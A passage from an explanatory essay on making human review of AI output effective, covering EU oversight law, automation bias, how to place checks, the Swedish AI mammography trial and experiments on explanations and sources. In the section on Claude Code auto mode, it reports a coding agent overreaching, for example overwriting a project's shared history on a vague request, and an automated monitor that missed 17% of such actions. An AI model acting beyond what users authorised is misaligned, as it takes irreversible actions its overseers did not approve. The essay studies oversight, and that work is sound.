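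*Article 14* has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. The organisation may not act on a result until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can waive this rule in policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, although mistakes in those areas can do the most harm.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a separate right, with exceptions, not to face decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. To stop organisations from avoiding this rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision, European regulators have said that human involvement must be meaningful. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must actually consider the case. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit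 agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports similar reasoning in draft guidance on the AI Act, under which a hiring system may still count as high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

It is hard to prove from records whether a person's involvement is meaningful. Suppose a loan officer handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day and agrees with the system on all of them. She has 72 seconds for each, which is strong evidence that she isn't really considering the difficult ones. If she handles 20 a day and always agrees, that alone proves little, and an inspector would have to look at individual cases where the system was wrong.

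### Whether a required check protects anyone

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in a 2022 paper that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies can also legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms, since an agency that faces criticism can point to the person with the final say. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. He then wants the public to have a chance to reject it.

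His first point has held up well for decisions such as diagnoses, where people in experiments have repeatedly followed wrong suggestions. It is weaker for work that a person can check against an outside source, such as a legal citation.

Since August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest have had to say that AI produced it. They are exempt if the text has gone through human editorial review and someone is responsible for its publication, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Careful review can justify leaving out the notice, but a hurried editor who misses half of the errors also removes it, and readers then have less reason to check for themselves.

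There is a case for naming a responsible person even if that person misses most errors. Someone refused a loan needs to be able to ask a human for reasons and get the decision changed. Without a responsible person, the bank can blame the software company, which can blame the bank's data. Responsibility also gives people a reason to check, although we can't tell from the court records how much, because the apparent fall in cases coincided with better models. In the New York trademark case, the judge could hold the lawyer responsible for filing the cases without reading them, and did not have to work out why the AI had invented them.

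Green's objection and this reply are compatible if the person held responsible also controls the conditions of the review. A loan officer with 72 seconds per application can explain a single refusal, but she can't shorten the queue, replace the system or stop using it. The manager who can do those things should answer for the errors that this pace makes likely. The officer should answer for the errors she had time to find.

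## Where in the work should human checks go?

A company that cannot check everything its AI systems produce has to decide which checks to keep and when they should happen. A check is worth its cost when

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss the error would cause > cost of the check

Suppose, for illustration, that a company uses AI to draft price quotes and 2% of them contain a serious error. Each error costs $5,000 because the company has to honour the wrong price, and checking a quote takes $20 of somebody's time. A reviewer who catches half of the errors saves an average of $50 per quote (2% × 50% × $5,000), which is more than the check costs. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, saves only $13.60, which is less than the check costs. To break even, the reviewer has to catch 20% of the errors.

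False alarms add to the cost. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment caught 49% of wrong assertions but also rejected 26% of correct ones. A reviewer with those rates would save $49 per quote. If redoing a sound quote costs $100, her false alarms would cost about $25 per quote, and after paying for the check, the company would be less than $4 ahead per quote.

The loss from a mistake depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. If a $50 phone call to the customer fixes a wrong price, and checking catches one wrong price in every 100 quotes, each check saves an average of 50 cents. Reversible mistakes can also wait for a batch review, but someone has to catch a payment to the wrong account before the money leaves.

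Waiting for a check also costs money. If a day's delay sends one customer in 50 to a competitor, and each lost customer costs $2,000, the delay adds an average of $40 to the $20 cost of the check. The $60 total is more than the $50 that even the better reviewer saves.

The formula uses a fixed detection rate, but people seem to catch a smaller share of errors as requests pile up. A reviewer who reads 30 quotes a week and catches half of the errors saves $1,500. If reading 90 quotes lowers her detection rate to 15%, she saves $1,350 and spends three times as long. An extra check therefore takes time and can also leave the reviewer with less attention for other checks.

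People can place a check at four points, each of which exposes different mistakes.

| When people check | What they can stop | What tends to get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | a wrong goal or a poor approach | mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| During it, at risky steps | a harmful action before it takes effect | harm that builds up over many ordinary steps |
| After it, on everything | any fault visible in the result | more and more faults as the queue grows |
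| After it, on a sample or selected cases | faults in the chosen items | faults in the rest |

### Before the work begins

A plan is short, and a mistake in it affects everything that follows. Suppose an AI's plan for a report misunderstands the request one time in ten, and the misunderstanding takes four hours to check and repair if it is found only at the end. If an analyst reads each plan for five minutes and catches half of these misunderstandings, she saves an average of 12 minutes of later work per report. She is also likely to engage with the plan if she resembles the Claude Code users who reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions.

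Many software reviewers now check the goal of a change after the code is written. In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In the same survey, 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem. One engineering manager asks his team to write a plan explaining the design and keep it with the code, so that reviewers can see what the author was trying to do. But he also accepts design and code in a single pull request, because AI makes it quick to try a design out. When a prototype takes an hour to build, a reviewer may learn more from looking at it than from reading a plan.

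The economists Matthias Fahn and Jin Li argue that line-by-line review suited code written at human speed. In their account, effective software teams have moved verification earlier, to specifications, constraints and tests, which makes "defining what counts as correct" the scarce skill. Mathematics is their clearest example of work that software can check. Once a proof-checking program has verified every step, a person mainly needs to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Fahn and Li offer no data, and they acknowledge that strategy, policy analysis and consulting have no such formal test.

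Written requirements can also mislead an agent. One developer told Newman and colleagues that AI agents sometimes follow documented decisions more strictly than anyone intended.

### During the work, at risky steps

Few of an agent's steps can do serious harm, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a way to identify them. The coding agent may read files and edit those inside the project without asking, because reading changes nothing and the user can inspect and undo the edits. A separate AI model checks most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It blocks any action that looks destructive or goes beyond what the user asked for, and the agent then looks for a safer way to continue. A person gets involved only if the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

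The model works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter stopped. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true share with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

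In most of the automated check's misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. This is a good place for a human check because the user knows what they meant and can answer in a few seconds if the agent says plainly what it is about to erase. Anthropic calls the automated check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

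### At the handover, by the author

Newman and colleagues also asked developers which changes to review practice they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. About 640 people answered, and some of their answers appear below.

| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
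| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors ask for review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Tools help decide which changes need review first | 17% | 8% |
| Meetings or messages promote a better review culture | 22% | 3% |

The two most popular strategies both shift work from reviewers to the author. One interviewee thought authors should have to "carefully review" their own code before asking anyone else to review it. The engineering manager who asks for plans also tells everyone to run the team's AI reviewer before opening a pull request, then runs it himself to see whether they did.

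The survey measured what developers found helpful, not whether it worked. Developers with many reviews waiting also have an interest in authors doing more of the work. Still, self-review should save time, since an author can fix a fault without explaining it to anyone. An author who misunderstood the task will probably miss that mistake in the finished code, so self-review is better at removing careless faults than at replacing a second reviewer.

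Authors and reviewers also need time for this work. Some interviewees said that merging more pull requests seems to help in performance reviews, and one mentioned a need to merge three a week. Fahn and Li similarly argue that, in organisations generally, AI makes it easy to produce the documents employers use to judge people. Careful checking remains slow and mostly invisible, they say, so people do too little of it. They want firms to count catching subtle errors towards promotion.

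### After the work, on everything or on a sample

Checking every item makes sense when there are few of them, an error would do serious harm, and each one can be checked quickly. For example, if looking up a legal citation takes two minutes, a lawyer can check all 60 in a brief in two hours, which is little time to spend to reduce the risk of losing a client's case.

A partial check can reveal that a document is unreliable if it contains many errors. In the New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. If the lawyer had looked up ten citations at random, he would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented case, which would have given him good reason to check the rest. If only one of the 60 had been invented, his chance of finding it would have been one in six.

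Random sampling is less effective at catching errors. If checking every quote loses money, checking a random tenth of them loses on average a tenth as much, because the average saving per check is the same. A sample is mainly useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong, which a company needs to know before it can apply the formula. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of quotes contain a serious error, a company needs about 150 checks in a row without finding one, or about 300 if its reviewers catch only half of the errors. Reviewers can spend longer on each item in a sample, which should help them catch more of the errors.

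Developers more often use their judgment to choose what to review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% said they had become more selective about what they look at within a pull request since AI-assisted programming arrived. 40% said they more often sort their queue by importance or by where they can add the most, and 36% said they more often adjust their attention to the risk. Respondents ranked selectivity within a pull request, more time for review and a narrower area of responsibility as about equally helpful. These choices make sense only if reviewers can tell which changes are risky. Reviewers who never read the changes they think are safe cannot learn when they are wrong about them. Checking a few of the skipped changes at random would let them find out.

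### Sorting the work by risk

Triage means sorting items so that some get full human review and others get less or none. Suppose 20 of 1,000 quotes are faulty, and software flags 80% of the faulty quotes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 114 quotes, 16 of them faulty. A reviewer who catches half of the errors she sees finds eight by reading the flagged quotes, compared with ten if she read all 1,000. The company gives up two catches, worth $10,000, and saves almost $18,000 in checking. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors is worth paying to read the flagged quotes. Errors are also more common among the flagged quotes, at 14% instead of 2%, which may help her notice them. However, the four faulty quotes that the software passed get no human review.

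The strongest test of triage comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022 to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other, an AI system called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or above.

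*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the follow-up results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

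| | With AI triage | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance that triage would be acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Triage therefore met this criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues said the study was too small to show this, according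 to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

Removing so many second readings did little damage because radiologists found few cancers at the lower risk scores. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted the cancers at each level of risk in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report on the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations at a score of 10, one in 212 at scores of 8 and 9, and only six in 30,464, or about one in 5,000, at scores of 1 to 7. Even if a second radiologist had doubled the number found at scores of 1 to 7, finding those six more cancers would have taken more than 30,000 extra readings.

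These counts include only the cancers that radiologists found. In earlier studies of the same AI version, examinations with a score of 10 contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening, but only 45% of interval cancers. The cancers that are hardest to see are therefore spread much more widely across the scores, and a radiologist who knows the score is low has one more reason to pass over them.

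Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's scores to influence the radiologists. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers, in effect using automation bias to improve accuracy. The unchanged rate of false alarms suggests that this bias did not cause more of them, although they warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time.

The trial compared two complete procedures, so it cannot separate the effect of triage from that of the marks on suspicious areas. The marks and scores probably account for most of the extra cancers found, since fewer readings alone would not find more. Some of those cancers may not matter to the patient. The AI-supported group had 68 cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group, and some cancers of this kind never become dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the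 trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. All the readings took place at one centre with one type of mammography machine, and 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging.

Other evidence supports this. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites a non-randomised study in which AI-supported reading raised cancer detection by 17% and cut the reading workload by 34%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

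Offices that want to copy this approach lack several things the trial had. The radiologists were judging images, not AI-generated work. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so triage decided only which ones got a second reading. The risk scores came from a system developed on more than 200,000 examinations, many with biopsy results. Cancer registries and two years of follow-up showed which cancers screening had missed. A consultancy that lets software decide which reports go unread has none of these safeguards and may never learn of its mistakes.

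### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may build her own judgment around it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. The AI's recommendation matched the answer agreed on by an expert panel in six scenarios and contained a plausible mistake in the other six. One group of 80 recorded their own answers before seeing the recommendation, and another group of 80 saw the recommendation first.

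When the advice was misleading, those who judged first got both the plan and the reason right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the others. They copied the mistaken advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the other group. When the advice was sound, the two groups did about equally well, at 65.2% and 66.2%. Those who judged first still corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of the cases where the AI was right, so committing to an answer did not stop them from learning from good advice.

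Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong. If the AI were wrong only one time in eight, as CORA was with the dermatology questions, and the differences stayed the same, judging first would raise overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. If the AI were wrong one time in 50, judging first would slightly lower overall accuracy, assuming the one-point disadvantage with correct advice is real. That disadvantage may be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a somewhat larger one.

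This may be why physicians in the diagnostic trial with GPT-4 did not score higher when they judged first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reported average scores of 85% for physicians who saw the AI's opinion first and 82% for those who gave their own first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so physicians had few bad suggestions to guard against by judging first.

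Judging first may also add a minute to a diagnosis or a loan decision, but for a 40-page report the reviewer would have to write the report herself. She can still write down roughly what she expects the main conclusion and key figures to be before she opens the draft.

Patients may care whether a physician assesses a case before seeing the AI's output, even where that order does not improve accuracy. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes experiments in which people read about medical consultations. They disliked physicians' use of AI for diagnosis, but the dislike disappeared if the physician had made an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. Their willingness to follow the medical advice varied much less.

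### How much a second check adds

If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch three quarters, because the second catches half of what the first missed. For the price quotes, the second check saves $25 and costs $20, so it barely pays for itself. If the second reviewer trusts the first and catches only a quarter of the remaining errors, together they catch 62.5%, and the second check saves $12.50, less than it costs.

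Two careful reviewers can also miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are typos that anyone would notice and the other half are outdated exchange rates that neither reviewer would think to look up. Each reviewer catches half of the errors, and together they still catch only that half. A second reviewer from finance would add far more than one from sales.

In mammography, two readers seem to miss many of the same cancers. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, about a tenth of the five per 1,000 that the trial's standard procedure found. If two equally good readers missed cancers independently and together found 73.8% of them, the share found in the trial, the second would account for about a third of the finds. The comparison is rough because the 0.44 comes from other screening programmes. The overlap is partly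 because many cancers are hard to see on the image. When researchers went back to the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, they found highly suspicious signs in only about 20% to 30%.

Second readers in the Swedish trial could also see the first reader's verdict, which is normal practice in that region. Hiding it would make the second reading more independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Examinations that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This method did better than conventional reading by two people.

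An AI second reader can also be influenced by the first reader's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had the physician's answer, and in 3% when it did not. A person who wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore give it the case without their own conclusion.

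In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% of developers had used or seen repeated AI review passes or multiple agents on one pull request, and the practice ranked among the most helpful ways to improve AI review. But some interviewees noticed that different passes caught the same issues.

### When software checks first

An automated check can make a later human check not worth its cost. If software corrects 80% of the wrong quotes, only 0.4% of the quotes that reach the reviewer are wrong. If she catches half of those, her check saves an average of $10 per quote but costs $20. The company would do better to move her to work where the software is weak or errors cost more. For contracts where an error costs $50,000, the same check after the same software would save an average of $100 per contract.

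The reviewer may also look less closely because she knows that something has already checked the work. Fahn and Li say that research on algorithm-assisted evaluation has found this effect, but they do not name the studies. In the Microsoft-led survey, 46% of the developers asked said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Newman and colleagues found helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review tools but none for overreliance.

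People may not take automated comments as seriously as a colleague's. In the same survey, 45% of respondents said authors failed to engage with AI-generated comments at least half the time. One interviewee said authors see an AI review and conclude that no human has looked at the change. Another let his reviewing agent post comments by itself until colleagues complained about how much it wrote. He now reads its comments before passing any on.

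When software replaces human reviewers altogether, a team also loses what people learned by reviewing. In the survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring opportunities than before AI-assisted programming, and 19% disagreed. One reviewer described himself as "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Another hesitates to let his review agent run by itself because reviewing is the main way he understands what is happening in the product. Respondents were divided on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up with the code (43% agreed and 38% disagreed).

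The formula for the value of a check leaves out such benefits, and a team may not notice it has lost them until something breaks and nobody knows the code well enough to fix it. If people read a random sample of the changes the software has cleared, the team would keep some of that knowledge and learn how often the software is wrong.

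## What makes a single check easier to do well?

Even when a check comes at the right point in the work, a reviewer may accept the AI's answer out of habit, or read it carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Researchers have tried to help by changing what the reviewer does and what the AI shows. Many of these ideas come from experiments with simulated AI that offered one suggestion at a time, and only some have also worked with language models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a change that helps with one kind of review may not help with another.

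### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people engage with a problem before they can accept an answer, for example by recording their own judgement first. Medicine and aviation already used them, including checklists. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In an online study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, but it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

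| | Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, and the three versions worked about equally well. But people without AI did much better on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions.

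Across all the questions, forcing made no difference. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt when the AI was right, by about five percentage points on a rough calculation. A team would therefore gain most from forcing where the AI often fails or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The trainee teachers who judged first lost almost nothing when the advice was sound, so the loss evidently varies.

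Participants found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less (3.62 out of 5 compared with 3.78), though the difference in liking could easily be due to chance. Greater liking and trust were associated with worse results on the questions the AI got wrong. A company that chooses review software by user preference may end up with the version that lets the most errors through.

Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of violence risk in psychiatry. They failed most clearly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. A form can make such a person type an answer before seeing the AI's, but the answer may be a guess they give up at once. Even experts who commit to a real estimate sometimes abandon it, as the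 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to office work. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that the language model GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks each contained one planted error. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

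People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered "what if" questions accepted the most. This was the only reliable difference in overreliance, and neither group differed reliably from the group without questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that the assumptions group was less likely to judge the work accurately than the group without questions. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend questions about assumptions, but their adjusted analysis gives little reason to expect these to work better than an ordinary review. Users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

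### Explanations that shorten the check

In many experiments, people trusted an AI more when it explained its answers, whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If someone asks an AI a question about a passage, reading its reasoning may take as much effort as reading the passage, so many people will do neither and simply accept the answer.

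In five experiments, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, they followed wrong answers less often with an explanation. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to read.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. For example, finding a way through a maze can take a long search, but following a line that the AI has drawn takes seconds, and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. The check is less informative when the route fails, because a line that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route is wrong, but there may still be another way out.

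Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In the five cases where it did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanation, when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

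Most of the explanations that failed described how the AI had reached its answer. An AI that labels a product review as positive may highlight the words that influenced it, but the reader still has to decide whether the review is positive. A quotation from a trusted source can settle a factual question. If an AI tells a lawyer that a contract allows early termination, a paragraph on how it interpreted the contract helps her little, but if it quotes the clause and gives its number, she can check the answer in half a minute. No explanation can make a sales forecast that easy to check, but it can show the growth rate the forecast assumes.

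In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding explanations and sources to language models' answers. In August 2024 they gave 308 people in the United States difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant. They prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and made half of them wrong.

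| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction for wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people started out believing wrong answers more than right ones. The differences between rows in the table therefore matter more than the levels.

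When the AI was wrong, more than two-thirds of people accepted its answer even with links to sources available, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. People who opened one answered those questions correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who opened one also took about twice as long over each question, and they may have been more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but an invented reference would make an answer seem just as credible to anyone who never tried to open it.

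Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil appeared alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Detail can therefore help a reviewer when she can check some of it against the conclusion. Kim and colleagues caution that contradictions may go unnoticed in longer or more technical answers.

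Showing the complete solution may help for the same reason. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, and showing all of it reduced reliance further. With a partial solution, the reader has to work out the missing steps.

### Aids that make the item easier to judge

Some evidence suggests that smaller units of work are easier to check well. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when the task was divided into separate parts whose goals and assumptions they could edit. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code changes. The developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, but the experiment did not test whether dividing complex code into pieces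 would have helped. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers said they were more willing to spend time on an AI-written change if its scope was limited, but the survey did not measure how many faults they caught.

Splitting work into small pieces has drawbacks. Ten small changes need ten approvals, and the reviewer's attention may fade as approvals pile up. Some faults appear only when the pieces are combined. If one change converts prices into euros and another rounds them to whole dollars, each can look correct while customers pay the wrong amount. A reviewer who checks small pieces still needs to check once that they work together.

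Reviewers can do stronger checks when AI-generated work comes with test results. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classifies researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code. About 53% mention running the code to see whether it works, and 22.5% mention inspecting its output. Only 19.4% mention reading the code, 7.5% comparing its results with a known answer, and 2.8% using a set of tests. Running a script catches crashes but can miss errors such as averaging the wrong column. If the AI included a comparison with last year's published figure, the researcher could check the script in a moment.

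The benefit of attaching tests depends on the reviewer knowing what they cover. In the laboratory study of coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues, people handed over most of the faulty code that had passed its visible checks. A useful attachment would therefore list the cases the tests cover and those they leave out. The experiment on sources gives some reason to expect this to help, but its participants answered trivia questions rather than reviewing code.

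Marking the uncertain parts of an answer helps less reliably. Kim and colleagues summarise research on language models that found some ways of showing uncertainty, such as highlighting doubtful passages or adding phrases of doubt, improved people's reliance and others did not. In the experiment with meals, stating the AI's confidence worked no better than an explanation without it, but the physicians who saw cues about how far to trust each recommendation scored higher.

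How much uncertainty marks help a reader depends largely on whether they fall on the claims that are wrong. Suppose an AI report contains 40 claims, four of them wrong, and the AI marks eight as uncertain. If three of the wrong claims are marked, a reader can find those three by checking only a fifth of the claims. If the marks fall at random, checking the marked claims finds fewer than one error on average, and the reader may trust the 32 unmarked claims more than if there were no marks.

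Evidence conflicts on whether labelling work as AI-generated helps people check it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 programmers were poor at recognising machine-generated code on their own. Those who knew where the code came from searched and verified more, and repaired it better. Singh and colleagues found no reliable effect of such a label on which changes developers accepted. The experiments measured different things, and someone repairing code has more reason to investigate than someone deciding whether to accept it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that a label may lose its effect once nearly every change carries it. A label showing which parts the AI wrote would be more useful, since a single pull request can mix human code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs.

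### Aids that keep the reviewer alert

After finding that reviewers approved more of agents' code over time, Yu and colleagues proposed three remedies but did not test them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' work, examine long runs of approvals by the same person, and show reviewers how their own approval rate has changed alongside later defects.

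Rotating reviewers should help if repetition dulls their attention. It would do little about an overlong queue, because the same number of people would still have the same amount of work. It could also make reviews worse, because newly rotated reviewers have less project context, and missing context is already the most common reason reviewers give for finding AI-written changes harder to approve.

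Looking for long runs of approvals is a better way to spot careless reviewing in some kinds of work than in others. Among the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed, even the later approval rate was only 42%, so fewer than one in 5,000 sets of ten reviews would be all approvals by chance. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and at that rate about one in five sets of 50 prompts would be all approvals even if the user read every one.

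A team can plant known errors in the review queue and remove them before they do harm. This tests whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic's planted command did. It might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, though the evidence that rarity affects detection comes mostly from studies of visual search.

Measuring one person's detection rate this way takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. The planted errors also need to resemble the AI's real mistakes, because a reviewer who learns to spot planted typos may get no better at finding an outdated exchange rate. Colleagues may resent planted errors they weren't told about, so a team would do well to announce the practice and use the results to judge the process instead of individuals.

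Some experimental evidence supports rewarding careful checking. In one of the maze experiments, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed the AI's mistakes less when correct answers paid more. That task had a known answer, which an employer usually lacks. A bonus for each completed review would reward quick approvals, and a bonus for each objection would reward false alarms. Planting errors is one way for an employer to reward accuracy, as long as wrongly rejecting sound work lowers the reviewer's score.

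The case for giving reviewers more time is weaker. Developers asked for more time in the survey by Newman and colleagues, and reviewers need enough to open a source or run a test. But time pressure did not change how often the pathology experts gave up a correct judgement. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers have something to check the work against.

### What workers want to see

In the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 802 employees rated qualities that make an AI great to work with, while 732 others rated the same qualities in a human colleague. The researchers grouped qualities with similar priorities, and one group of 11 describes an AI that shows its actions, sources, uncertainty and limits, keeps track of the work, and signals where a person needs to decide. Respondents wanted eight of these more strongly from an AI than from a person.

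The most common reason people gave for valuing these qualities was being able to judge the AI's output (27% of explanations), followed by keeping the work moving (21%) and not having to teach the system (20%). One respondent wanted a summary that would "clearly point out whether a statement is fact-based or inferred". An interviewee wanted the AI to say in advance when it was not good at a task. With a human colleague, people can ask a question or draw on years of working together. They are less able to do either with an AI, and one interviewee complained that its quality swings unpredictably from excellent to worse than useless.

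Respondents also wanted the AI to disagree with them when they were wrong. This matters for review because people learn nothing from an agreeable AI's approval of their conclusions. Respondents were much less willing to let the AI take responsibility. In 59% of their explanations for giving low ratings to qualities such as ownership, they said that accountability had to stay with people.

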